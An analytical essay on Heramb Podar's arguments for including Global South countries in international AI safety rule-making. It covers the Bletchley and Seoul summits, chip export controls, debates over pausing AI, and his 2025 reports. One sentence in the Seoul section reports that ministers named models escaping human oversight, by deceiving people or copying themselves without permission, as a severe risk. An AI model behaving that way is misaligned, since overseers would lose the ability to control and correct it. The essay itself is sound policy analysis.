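# Heramb Podar on Asian and Global South perspectives in international AI safety

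## The first AI summits and Podar's early notes, 2023 to 2024

Heramb Podar is an Indian writer on AI policy. On the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, he describes himself as a research fellow at the Center for AI and Digital Policy and a student at the Indian Institute of Technology in Roorkee. He has also worked with Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns on AI. According to his biography at Erevna, a Harvard-hosted site, he interned at the Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future, and wrote a book on cryptocurrency policy in India.

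Podar argues that countries outside the small group that leads AI development should help write the international rules on AI safety, because rules that leave these countries out will miss what matters most to the people living under them (Podar and co-authors, 2025). In his forum post on that report, *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide* (2025), he adds that including these countries would make international agreements more legitimate, which would benefit richer countries too.

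Most of the countries Podar has in mind belong to the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. He notes in his post that contributors from eight of these countries wrote the joint report. How far early rule-making left the Global South out depends on what happened at two meetings, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024.

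### What Bletchley and Seoul were for

Bletchley was the first of the AI summits, a series of intergovernmental meetings. It focused on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warned that a model's design, training data and uses interact in ways nobody can reliably predict, so governments, companies and academics would have to study the risks together. The organisers planned to invite "a small number of countries", along with academics, companies and civil society groups that had already thought about the subject. These terms favour states that already have AI companies or officials who work on AI.

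The summit's main result was the Bletchley Declaration, a political text that was not legally binding. A minister told the UK Parliament that 28 governments had signed it, reached a shared understanding of the risks and opportunities of frontier AI, and agreed to work together on them. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a foreign policy think tank, the work left for later was to identify "AI safety risks of shared concern" and build policies for them. After the summit, Rishi Sunak's government announced the first AI safety institute.

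An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests AI models and advises on their risks. Governments wanted such institutes because they had little evidence of their own on what the newest models could do. In the Seoul texts, published by the Australian government as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), leaders said they needed a "reliable, interdisciplinary, and reproducible body of evidence" on which to base policy. They expected the institutes to share test methods, data sets and, where appropriate, information about particular models. There was also a diplomatic motive. In August 2024, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued that an Indian institute would keep India in the international conversation and might help to head off burdensome regulation.

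The Seoul summit, co-hosted by the UK and South Korea, produced more detailed texts than Bletchley had. On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration, and in an annex they set out their ambition to build an international network for the science of AI safety. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their frontier models. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement and agreed to work out the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. The dangers they named were models that give real help to someone making chemical or biological weapons and models that escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people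 or copying themselves without permission. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris.

*India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, a Transformer article on the 2026 Delhi summit, describes safety as the sole focus of the first two summits. That description fits Bletchley better than Seoul, where leaders treated innovation and inclusivity as goals equal to safety.

### Who was there

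The UK government published attendance lists for both summits. The Global South count below covers developing countries in the four regions named above. It excludes Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Israel as rich industrial economies. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Türkiye are borderline, so a separate column adds them. "Asia" means South, East and South-East Asia, rich or poor. The Bletchley row includes the UK, which is missing from the list because it was the host. No row counts the EU as a government.

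| Meeting or document | Governments | Global South | With the three borderline states | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, attendance | 28 | 8 | 11 | 7 |
| Seoul, attendance | 20 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Seoul Declaration, signatories | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, signatories | 27 | 8 | 11 | 6 |

The eight Global South countries at Bletchley, as listed in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), were Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. They made up under a third of the governments there, but they included several of the world's most populous countries, and the minister could fairly tell Parliament that the signatories represented a majority of the world's people. The summits excluded the Global South only in part. India and China attended both, while Thailand, Vietnam, Pakistan and Bangladesh attended neither. The exclusion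 fell mostly on smaller and poorer states, though not only on them.

The number probably fell by less than the apparent half between the two summits. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 20 governments, but eight countries not on that list signed the Ministerial Statement, including Chile, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico and Nigeria. Brazil is neither on the list nor among the signatories. China joined the discussions in Seoul but did not sign.

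The row for the Seoul Declaration most strongly supports Podar's complaint. No Global South government signed the declaration, whose annex announced the network of safety institutes, and the only Asian signatories were Singapore, South Korea and Japan. India joined the ministers' discussion of thresholds and shared guidelines the next day, but it was not a founder of the network. The leaders did promise to bring "a wide range of international stakeholders" into later conversations. However, the ministers tied developing countries' participation in joint discussions to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and they linked outside testing of frontier models to the places where companies develop them. A country that only uses such models gets little from that arrangement except advice. The ministers did accept that test methods should take account of different cultures and languages, a point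 Podar and his co-authors later pressed.

No Indian university, company or civil society group is listed under its own name among the non-government guests at either summit. Chinese organisations attended both summits, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Alibaba at Bletchley.

### How to get a hearing

In these years Podar wrote mostly short notes and comments on the EA Forum, some of which he copied to LessWrong, a related site. The notes below deal with how governments come to act on AI. They do not mention Bletchley or Seoul, but much of what he wrote applies to the summit texts.

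Podar repeatedly argued, for practical reasons, that people worried about catastrophic AI risk should take present harms more seriously. After working with policy organisations outside the effective altruism movement, he found that many of them regarded talk of human extinction as fringe, although they were natural allies on AI regulation. In his view, policymakers rarely look past the end of their terms and they move in small steps. A government might begin with some monitoring of risks and only later require audits, and a large measure usually needs a precedent of similar size. He thought that working on harms officials already recognise would help advocates gain access to them, and that human rights arguments were especially underused, given that governments already accept human rights as a norm.

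The risk in this advice is that advocates never get past the issue they start with. Winning a rule on biased hiring software does not obviously bring a rule on frontier models any closer. Podar drew on experience and offered no evidence that one leads to the other.

He also wanted more people from the movement to answer public consultations, in which governments ask for comments before making a rule. Another forum user agreed, and suspected that years of written evidence to British parliamentary inquiries, going back to 2016, had helped make extreme AI risk a respectable subject in the UK before its government took it up. The timing fits, but this is one person's interpretation. Podar advised that submissions ask for things that build on existing policy or shift it. His example of a bad request was a National Youth Council without a mandate, because politicians who used to ignore a youth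 organisation would ignore the council instead.

In another note, Podar wrote that agreeing to build "safe, trustworthy, and human-centric AI" amounts to an open invitation for each country to write its own definitions. The Seoul signatories used nearly the same words, "safe, secure and trustworthy" and "human-centric", without defining them, so a government could sign and carry on with whatever it was already doing. The criticism applies less to the ministers' passages on severe risk, which describe particular dangers, but even there the ministers left the thresholds for later. In a related note, Podar worried about this sequence, in which politicians set broad goals and working groups fill in the technical meaning afterwards, because it leaves room for companies to present weak measures as safety. He later softened that view, replying that "there is a balance".

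Podar questioned putting much faith in testing. He doubted that anyone had a good answer to what should happen after an institute audits a model and finds something wrong, because researchers understand too little of a model's inner workings to isolate the cause of a given behaviour. The companies at Seoul gave a partial answer when they said they would hold back a model whose risks crossed a threshold. Holding a model back does not repair it, and the decision stays with the company.

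### Chips and the race with China

Podar thought the Biden administration's chip export controls were a step in the right direction. Because of them, he came to believe that compute governance, the control of AI through the specialised chips needed to train it, could work. But he wrote that American officials wanted to slow China's technological progress, while safety advocates wanted to slow dangerous AI, and that the two groups would eventually diverge. He also expected the controls to make China more likely to treat AI as a race.

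The record mostly supports him on the aims of the policy. Earlier rules had tried to keep American chips from the Chinese military without restricting ordinary trade, but shell companies evaded them. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the Biden administration then abandoned this distinction and barred sales of high-end AI chips to any entity operating in China. Nover's *Biden has one week left* describes the further controls of January 2025 as mainly a way to keep the United States ahead. Donald Trump's administration went further that spring. *Continuity in Competition* (2025), from the Indian think tank the Takshashila Institution, records new licensing requirements in April for weaker chips that Biden had not restricted, and letters in May telling makers of chip-design software to stop supplying China.

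The controls can still improve safety by slowing dangerous training runs, whatever the intent behind them. But the two aims could conflict, for example if China offered to limit its own training runs in exchange for chips. China's conduct at the summits is mixed evidence for his prediction of a race, since it kept attending but did not sign at Seoul.

### The comment on pausing AI

The longest of these pieces is a comment on a forum post that argued for an international pause on training the most powerful models until developers can show that the models are safe. Podar probably wrote the comment between March and October 2024, because the post mentions Claude 3, released that March, and the comment appears below his October piece on autonomous weapons in the list of his contributions.

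Podar did not reject a pause in principle, but he wrote that countries agreeing to one would have to trust each other to keep to it, and that the means of verification were weak. Advocates of a pause usually propose tracking large stocks of chips, since frontier training needs so many of them. Tracking works only as long as that remains true, and better algorithms steadily reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability.

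He then asked when a pause would end. A pause is meant to give researchers time to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Podar was not sure the problem has a definite end point, and he saw no definition of acceptable behaviour that all parties accept. Anyone who calls for a pause should therefore say what would allow work to resume. Advocates say training may restart once tests find no dangerous capabilities or developers can otherwise verify safety, but the dispute then becomes which tests to use. Without agreed conditions, a pause could last indefinitely or end as soon as one government lost patience.

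His remaining objection, which connects the comment with his later work, is that a pause hurts the countries that stand to gain most from AI, "or think that they do". He placed these largely in the Global South. Supporters of a pause answer that it would affect only the most advanced general-purpose systems, so a clinic or a farm service could keep using the tools it has. That answer is strong where today's models are good enough, but weaker where a country is waiting for models that handle its languages well or cost less to run. Podar's hedge matters because a government that merely expects to gain will resist a pause as firmly as one that would actually gain.

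He also observed that draft laws and national strategies seldom mentioned existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. That was broadly fair, though by then the ministers at Seoul had mentioned AI that evades human control in a joint statement, and eight Global South governments had signed it.

Podar's claim that pausing is "a really bad look for people in office" has aged least well. He reasoned that a politician who backed a pause would seem to block innovation, would anger the technology lobby and would have no precedent to cite. American opinion already looked more favourable than that. In a survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, reported in the discussion of *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, 51% of Americans supported a pause on AI research and 25% opposed it. YouGov polls that worded the question differently found between 58% and 61% in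 favour. Podar gave such figures little weight because the framing of a question can sway the answer and respondents give up nothing by agreeing. The majority held across the different wordings, which answers the first objection fairly well but not the second.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have since introduced a bill for a moratorium on building data centres. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht treats this as a way to pause AI, because frontier AI cannot grow without new data centres. He thinks the moratorium is bad policy and worse politics, and predicts that it would crash the AI market. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* replies that a pause buys time to improve the situation and that his milder remedies are inadequate, which addresses whether a pause is wise but not whether it wins votes.

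So at least two prominent members of Congress did not think this would look too bad. Both are on the left, however, and sponsoring a bill is far easier than enforcing one. A moratorium on construction can also attract voters whose concern is electricity bills. The same Rethink Priorities survey suggests why a cautious politician might still avoid a pause. It found that 70% of Americans wanted an AI regulator like the Food and Drug Administration, and only 21% did not, so a politician can respond to public worry by supporting a regulator instead of a pause.

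## The January 2025 report written for the Paris summit

Podar made his case most fully in *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, a report with Baffour and other colleagues that came out just before the third AI summit, which France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The report gives the governments of the Global North (the richer industrial countries) six reasons to include the Global South in international rule-making and five objectives to work towards.

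Podar is the primary author, with ten co-authors, and all eleven belong to national branches of Encode. Eight of them signed the opening call to action, one each from India, Bangladesh, Uzbekistan, Saudi Arabia, Lebanon, Ghana, Nigeria and Kenya. Two of the co-authors who did not sign come from the American branch. No author is from Latin America, China or South-East Asia. The signatories write as youth advocates and do not speak for their governments. Podar posted the report on the EA Forum on 26 January, fifteen days before the summit opened, which left little time to change its agenda.

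The recommendations are for the Global North. The authors left the question of what Southern governments should do to a later report.

### Six arguments for inclusion

Podar and colleagues illustrate each argument with a "case in point", usually from outside AI. They begin with regulatory arbitrage, which is when a company moves an activity to the country with the weakest rules. Their example is the toxic waste that companies in rich countries shipped to poorer ones in the 1980s and 1990s, until governments adopted a treaty, the Basel Convention. They expect AI companies to exploit weak rules in the same way.

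The history is accurate. Chasek (2023) explains in *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes* that stricter disposal laws in rich countries led companies to look for cheaper sites abroad. In 1988 one ship, the *Khian Sea*, dumped 4,000 tons of American incinerator ash in Haiti. The 1989 treaty let exporters send hazardous waste to countries with poorer facilities only if the importing government had full information and agreed in writing. In 1995 developing countries and their allies won an amendment that bans all such exports from rich countries to poor ones, though it didn't enter into force until 2019. Poorer countries therefore made the rules stricter by taking part, which is what Podar and colleagues want for AI.

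It is less certain that the treaty stopped the arbitrage. In *Waste of Effort*, Kellenberg and Levinson (2014) compared yearly waste shipments between pairs of countries before and after one of them ratified the treaty, and found almost no evidence of a reduction. Their study came before the ban took effect. Chasek also credits the treaty with helping to end some of the worst dumping, a change that might not show up in total tonnage. The United States had not joined, although every other member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, had done so by February 1998.

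Frontier AI development is much harder to move abroad than waste. Exporting waste takes a ship and a willing buyer, but a company that disliked American rules could not simply train its next model in Ghana, because it would need an enormous number of specialised chips and the electricity to run them. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* puts about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in the United States and 15% in China as of May 2025. Announced plans do little to spread this capacity to other countries. According to *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026), the American share of AI data-centre power capacity could rise from 67% in 2024 to 73% in 2030.

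A few countries outside the West could still become training sites. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome*, argued that India, Singapore and others might host the training of dangerous models, and assumed this would take a data centre of at least ten megawatts. Projects are now much larger. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated in November 2026, projects 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi by December and 1,000 by early 2028, and Reliance Industries plans a one-gigawatt site in the Indian state of Gujarat. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Gulf states are courting developers with energy and capital, so weak safety rules need not be the attraction. This is a good reason to bring India and the Gulf states into an agreement on training, but not to bring in the more than 150 countries that have no data centres for advanced AI, by the count in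 ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

The waste comparison fits the use of models better. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that a national regulator has no authority outside its territory, so a determined company can run its model elsewhere. A company could also try out a medical or lending system where no regulator would check it, and the people there would bear the harm, as people living near the waste dumps did. Podar and colleagues seem to have this in mind when they write of companies passing risks to the most vulnerable communities.

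Companies also use the threat of arbitrage to argue for weaker rules. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), OpenAI has warned that AI development will move to places with minimal oversight. Rich countries with small markets also worry about arbitrage, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) raises this concern for the UK. Common rules would counter the companies' argument as well as protect poorer countries, but only if the United States adopted them too.

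The next argument is that AI risks cross borders, so one country with weak rules can endanger the rest. The example is the 2008 Chinese milk scandal, in which milk and infant formula contaminated with melamine, a toxic chemical, harmed more than 300,000 children and led 24 countries to impose bans. But nearly all of those children lived in China, and the bans are evidence that importing countries could protect themselves. China already belonged to the World Health Organization and the World Trade Organization. China's own inspections failed, so the scandal supports helping countries enforce rules more than it supports giving them a say in writing them.

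Sumaya Nur Adan gives a better example in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, an essay she wrote for the research organisation GovAI in 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. If one country fails to stop the publication of software that helps people design biological weapons, the consequences could be global. Such software needs relatively little computing power, so people in many countries could build it, and border controls can't stop others from downloading it.

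Podar and colleagues then argue that the Global South may dismiss an agreement made without it as Western or neo-colonial, and cite the Global Compact for Migration, a non-binding UN agreement of 2018. But the compact's main opponents were richer states. The United States left the talks in 2017, and in the General Assembly vote 152 countries supported the compact while the United States, Israel, Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic opposed it. Southern governments had a say in the compact and mostly supported it. The closest parallel in AI is a widely supported text that powerful countries refuse to sign, as the United States and the UK did in Paris.

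Adan suggests that the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, both led by major economies, faltered because the countries left out came to distrust them. That distrust may have contributed, but the decisive setbacks were France's withdrawal from the investment talks in 1998 and the European Parliament's rejection of the counterfeiting treaty in 2012.

Many countries are absent from AI agreements. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports that 118 of the UN's 193 member states have joined none of seven major AI governance initiatives, and that only seven have joined all of them. The examples do not show that absence leads to later resistance. The Basel talks are better evidence for the value of taking part. According to the United Nations, the number of states at the drafting sessions rose from 24 to almost 80, and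 developing countries then tightened the treaty from within.

Podar and colleagues' example of local knowledge is M-PESA, a Kenyan service for sending and storing money by mobile phone. They report that it lifted 194,000 households, or 2% of Kenyan households, out of poverty, but also exposed people to fraud and opaque pricing and concentrated power in a few companies. This is good reason to think that Kenyans know things about digital finance that others do not. But the argument is about lessons that richer countries have overlooked, and Podar and colleagues do not describe any of the innovative responses they say policymakers in these regions found.

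M-PESA is not an AI system either, but Adan points to knowledge more directly related to AI, held by people in the Global South who collect and label training data. Abungu and colleagues add those who rate models' answers for use in training, and think that governments with many such workers could use this position to make models safer.

The argument for common standards rests on a comparison with aviation, where a UN agency and the airlines' trade association maintain safety rules that benefit every country. These rules have succeeded, but a country has to satisfy other countries before its aircraft can land abroad, whereas people can use a foreign AI model over the internet without its developer having to satisfy anyone. Engineers also know far more about what makes an aircraft safe than anyone knows about what makes AI safe.

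Countries can also share a standard without having written it together. Adan notes that many countries adopted or imitated the EU's data protection law, which they had no part in writing. Podar and colleagues answer this later in their text, arguing that principles such as openness and explainability can be impractical in the Global South because they assume that people have access to a system and some power to contest it. That is a good reason to consult these countries before fixing a standard, but it also means that a single uniform standard may be the wrong aim. Bennett School's *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025) describes regional forums that pursue shared safety outcomes by methods suited to local needs. This approach is looser than aviation's but probably easier to agree on.

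The report's final argument is about fairness, under the slogan "nothing about us without us". The Global South has 88% of the world's people, and the report cites evidence that facial recognition is less accurate on darker skin. A company could correct that fault with better data and testing, without any government having a seat at a summit. But more accurate facial recognition would also make surveillance easier, and some of the people affected might not want it at all. Whether to use such a system is a political choice, and the people subject to it have a claim to take part even when it works perfectly. The fairness argument is therefore stronger than the example used to support it, and it doesn't depend on predicting what excluded countries will do.

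### The costs that GovAI weighed

None of the six arguments deals with the costs of inclusion. Adan began with them. She gives three reasons why policymakers in rich countries prefer to discuss AI in small groups such as the G7:

- A small and similar group reaches agreement faster, and more parties could delay a deal or wreck it.
- Most of the risk comes from the few countries that host leading AI companies, so for now it may be enough if those countries agree.
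- Rules agreed in a small group can spread later. The plan for a global minimum tax on companies began in the OECD and the G20 and grew to include more than 130 countries.

Adan grants that these reasons have merit. She mainly replies that AI capabilities spread as development gets cheaper and knowledge circulates, so an exclusive arrangement will probably fail unless it eventually expands. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) also considers effectiveness perhaps the strongest argument for wider involvement, since bad actors can move or hide their location. The figures on data centres suggest that Adan's reply is weaker for training, which remains concentrated, but it is stronger for openly released models, which people anywhere can adapt. A handful of governments might control the largest training runs for years and still have no control over how others use models already released.

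Adan argues that rules may not spread by themselves, because early agreements can fix terms that make it harder to win wider support later. For instance, a developing country may see a text that stresses the dangers of spreading technology as an attempt to hold it back. Abungu and colleagues similarly worry that Southern governments might come to see highly capable AI as crucial to their development and treat safety rules as an obstacle. Adan thinks countries that helped from the start are more likely to stay committed.

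She also makes a geopolitical argument that Podar and colleagues do not. If Western governments leave these countries out, China may bring them into a rival coalition. China had already announced an AI study group within BRICS. A minister in Washington or London would probably find this argument more persuasive than an appeal to fairness, although it treats the Global South partly as something to be won.

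Adan offers no real solution to the first drawback. She accepts that small meetings are sometimes appropriate and asks only that governments balance efficiency against inclusion. A year later, in *Voice and Access in AI*, Adan, Trager and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to give these countries more voice and access while meeting the security and commercial concerns of the states that lead in AI. Podar and colleagues ask for technology transfer and early access to safety evaluations without discussing those concerns, and a Northern government would probably object on those grounds.

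### Why governments stay away

Podar and colleagues list three reasons why Global South governments might not take part in the summits: the hosts did not invite them, they lacked the capacity and resources to contribute, or the agenda neglected their concerns. Podar and colleagues do not say which reason applies to which country. The first must explain much of the absence from Bletchley, which had a short guest list.

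The reasons can also reinforce each other. A government without AI specialists is unlikely to be invited, and without invitations it has little reason to hire them. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026), which uses a newer name for largely the same countries as the Global South, describes how unequal education, digital infrastructure and access to decisions sustain a cycle of dependency and exclusion.

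As a remedy, Podar and colleagues propose consulting absent governments after each summit. These governments would comment on the summit's resolutions and suggest items for the next agenda. The network of AI safety institutes could hold parallel consultations at bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. This would cost little and might improve later agendas. But governments that comment afterwards cannot change what others have signed, and short-staffed ministries would have another meeting to prepare for.

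The network is also an awkward channel for the absent governments' complaints, because they have almost no representation in it. No Global South government helped to found it. Kenya has since joined, and *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) identifies it as the only African member. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) counts two Global South members out of eleven, Kenya and Singapore, though Singapore is a rich country.

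### Five objectives and their deadlines

Each of the five objectives has a timetable.

| Objective | First step | Later steps |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety institutes in the Global South | Feasibility study within six months | Plan and funding proposals within one year, groundwork within two |
| A global moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons, which attack targets without a human decision on each attack | Technical workshop within four months | Technical report within one year |
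| Responsible use of AI for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals | Working group within three months | Draft guidelines within six months, pilot projects within one year |
| Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Task force within three months | Report within one year |
| Less language and cultural bias | Design of stress tests begins within three months | Results within one year |

All the first steps are studies, meetings or preparations, even the one towards a ban on weapons. That fits Podar's view that governments move in small steps. However, the report names no government to lead the work and no budget for it. Podar had warned elsewhere against asking for a youth council without a mandate, and a working group without a host has much the same weakness.

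Some of the detailed recommendations are more concrete. Under the third objective, aid agencies would have to audit the safety and ethics of an AI project before starting it. The report cites the Millennium Villages Project, which encouraged African farmers to grow maize. The farmers then struggled to sell the surplus because markets were far away, and many lacked the water the crop needed. This example supports its conclusion better than most of the earlier ones, because the planners could have checked the local conditions they overlooked. Audits were less urgent at USAID, the American aid agency named in the report. According to a footnote, its foreign assistance programmes had only two AI systems in use in May 2023. The Trump administration closed the agency in 2025.

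The report calls for governments to assess an AI system's effects on human rights before anyone deploys it, as many already do for the environmental effects of building projects. It also calls for Northern safety institutes to send their evaluations to Southern governments before deployment. This may be the cheapest useful measure, because the institutes have already done the testing, but it would need the developer's consent when the results are confidential.

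The stress tests for cultural bias are harder to defend. Northern regulators would test their own rules against simulated Southern scenarios, which fits poorly with the principle of "nothing about us without us". The report also proposes safety evaluations across continents, and gives the example of a medical model that performs well in Europe but fails in Africa because diseases and health services differ. A joint evaluation with African doctors would find such a fault more reliably than a simulation.

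### Safety institutes for the Global South

The first objective is the most developed. Podar and colleagues fear that countries without safety institutes will become passive recipients of rules that do not suit them. The feasibility study would identify the obstacles to creating such institutes and the resources they need. Meanwhile, the existing institutes in the North would help.

Northern partners would write "localised adaptation blueprints", which are versions of their own safety protocols that a Southern partner can adopt in parts. A blueprint would map a region's particular risks, adapt AI systems to local languages and cultures, and set out phases based on how developed a country's regulation and infrastructure are. A country with no AI law might start by monitoring a few public systems and leave the rest for later. The danger is that the Northern protocol remains the starting point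 and the local partner only adjusts it, although the report calls for the two sides to work together.

This matters because existing institutes concentrate on problems that may not be priorities elsewhere. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* describes them as designed to monitor only frontier models, for dangers such as biological and cyber risks, loss of control and election interference. A copy of such an institute in Dhaka or Accra would have no tools for checking a faulty welfare system and little leverage over frontier developers, which are mostly in other countries. It could do more good by testing the systems local people already use, in their own languages.

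Northern institutes would also agree emergency protocols with the most vulnerable governments for sending them experts and resources after an algorithmic failure or an AI-driven security threat. The report does not specify who would declare an emergency or who would pay. According to *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing*, the new institutes have a few dozen staff each and an average budget of ten million dollars, so they could advise by telephone but could hardly send teams abroad.

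The remaining proposal is for long-term partnerships that include joint research, technology transfer, and fellowships for researchers and policymakers from the Global South. Its model is the Global Health Security Agenda, through which countries share knowledge and help each other prepare for outbreaks. Fellowships are the easiest part to start, since one institute can offer them without waiting for a treaty or the feasibility study.

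In his forum post, Podar added "Regional" in brackets before the mention of the institutes, a word that is not in the report's own objective. Regional institutes would make the plan more affordable, because ten million dollars a year is a lot for a small ministry but much less when a dozen governments share it. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* proposes such an institute for the whole continent, which would do research and testing and represent African priorities abroad. Its member governments would still have to agree on which languages and uses of AI to test first.

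## The July 2025 case for national policy and middle powers

The January 2025 report left open what Southern governments should do. Podar addressed part of that question on his own in *Why Engaging with Global Majority AI Policy Matters*, posted on 2 July 2025. Over the previous six to eight months, he had helped draft recommendations and official statements addressed to recipients including Chile, Lesotho, Malaysia, Israel and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the African Union's human rights body. Israel is an unusual inclusion because it is a rich industrial economy.

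In January Podar wanted the richer countries to open their meetings and help build safety institutes. In July he wanted each country to have sound rules of its own, and he asked the readers of two mostly Western forums to help write them. A more inclusive international system might then grow out of these national rules.

The full text is on LessWrong, while the EA Forum version is a four-point summary. The two mostly agree, but the summary also lists "data colonialism", in which foreign companies take data from poorer countries, as a threat. Podar does not discuss it in the full text.

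### National law as a last safeguard

Podar starts from the weakness of rules made elsewhere. He asks what would happen if lobbyists weakened the EU's AI Act, and notes that the United States had already dropped President Biden's executive order on AI. His worry about Europe was reasonable, as the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the act's requirements for high-risk systems. Podar argues that if foreign and international rules fail, national laws and guidance are "a final line of retreat", and that even modest improvements to them can reduce misuse.

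The misuse he has in mind is mostly by governments. In many Global Majority countries the state is the most powerful actor, so a ministry, a police department or an office that buys software may make the important decisions about AI. He singles out biometric surveillance, automated welfare decisions and predictive policing. His historical examples are Rwanda, where perpetrators of the 1994 genocide used bureaucratic categories to identify victims, and apartheid South Africa, which collected data to enforce racial segregation.

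Neither case involved AI, but both support his point that a government can do great harm with simple records. They also show a difficulty with relying on AI laws, because a government that intends to persecute people can repeal such laws or ignore them. The apartheid government classified people by race under its own law, the Population Registration Act of 1950.

National safeguards probably do the most good when they limit what a state collects before a worse government inherits the files. Rwanda is the better example. The Belgian colonial administration put ethnic labels on identity cards in the 1930s, about sixty years before militias checked those cards at roadblocks. A rule against recording ethnicity, adopted at any time in between, would have taken away one of the militias' tools.

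National law offers less protection against dangers that start abroad. Lesotho can decide what its ministries buy, but not how a company in California trains a model. Malaysia is trying to reach further. According to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill* (2026), the country's National AI Office published proposals on 10 July 2026 for a law that would cover AI systems throughout their life cycle, including remote and service-based ones. As proposed, the law could cover a foreign model that Malaysians use over the internet, but enforcing it against a developer with no office in the country would be much harder.

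### How much a single submission can do

Effective altruists often choose problems partly by how neglected they are, because extra work should achieve more where few others are working. Podar applies this to public consultations. Some that he contributed to drew fewer than ten submissions. He found that governments often copied or lightly adapted international texts, such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and sometimes misread them. One policy document wrongly assumed that only European countries could join the Council of Europe's AI treaty. He concludes that people without millions in funding or an office in the capital can shape how a ministry sees the risks with one well-argued submission.

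The treaty error is Podar's best evidence, because an outsider can correct such a mistake in a sentence and the ministry has no reason to resist. But he does not name a law or policy that a government changed after reading one of his submissions. The ministry may also receive few submissions because experienced groups have learned that it ignores their comments. The four places below give some idea of how much influence a comment might have.

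The African Commission's consultation was not especially neglected. The commission ordered a study of AI and human rights in 2021 and later asked the public to comment on a draft, as the Centre for Human Rights, University of Pretoria, announced in *The African Commission invites input on its draft study on artificial intelligence*. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint Input on the ACHPR’s Draft Study on Human and Peoples’ Rights* (2025) asked for rules designed around children. ICNL (2025), which works on the law governing civil society, sent joint comments with four members of an African digital rights alliance, so a count of submissions can understate how many organisations took part. But these groups raised concerns about human rights, so someone who wanted the commission to consider loss of control over AI might still have been one of the few to raise it.

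A good comment on the draft might also have reached diplomats who never read it, because Solomon Ayele Dersso, the commissioner who led the study, described the commission's work to the UN's disarmament office in *Submission of the African Commission on Human and Peoples’ Rights’ Focal Point* (2025).

Chile is less encouraging. Researchers writing in *Big Data & Society* (2025) analysed 51 sessions of debate on AI legislation there in 2023 and 2024, and found that participants tended to soften or set aside contentious points. When the AI bill reached the Senate, it no longer provided for an independent advisory council or a dedicated enforcement authority, according to CADE's *Chile’s Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate*. Deslandes reported in *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the bill was still before Congress in June 2026. A short submission from abroad may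 easily improve a definition, but it is unlikely to settle a political fight over whether to pay for a new regulator.

Lesotho adopted an AI policy in 2025. The OECD's summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Policy and Implementation Plan* (2026) lists its aims as economic development, more efficient public services and innovation. In a later statement to an international meeting, the Government of Lesotho listed four priorities: skills and institutions, open software and data, digital infrastructure, and risk-based regulation by sector. It said that without skills and institutions a country cannot "negotiate global rules from an informed position", which is close to Podar's view. The priorities do not include severe risks from frontier models. To add them, an advocate would have to persuade a small government to devote scarce staff time to a danger it can do little about.

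Podar had finished the work he describes at least a year before Malaysia's National AI Office asked for comments on the bill, so any early influence would have been more on officials' thinking than on its text.

More groups also work in the field now. The Global Center on AI Governance, a research group, reports contributing to AI strategies, technical advisory bodies and the G20. It is also a founding partner of a Global South network for AI safety research, along with groups from India and Brazil. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South* lists the network's first projects, which include tests of models in several languages, guidelines for buying AI systems and an evaluation of health information systems. The purchasing guidelines address the government decisions that worry Podar. As such groups grow, another general submission will add less than it does now, and specialised knowledge of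 a country or a technology will become more valuable.

### Middle powers as mediators

A middle power is a state that has less influence than the United States or China but can still convene others and shape agreements. Podar suggests that South Africa, Brazil and Indonesia could become trusted mediators between the Global North and South on AI. He cites as precedents the Non-Aligned Movement of countries that stayed out of the Cold War blocs, the BRICS group of large emerging economies, and the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on genetically modified organisms.

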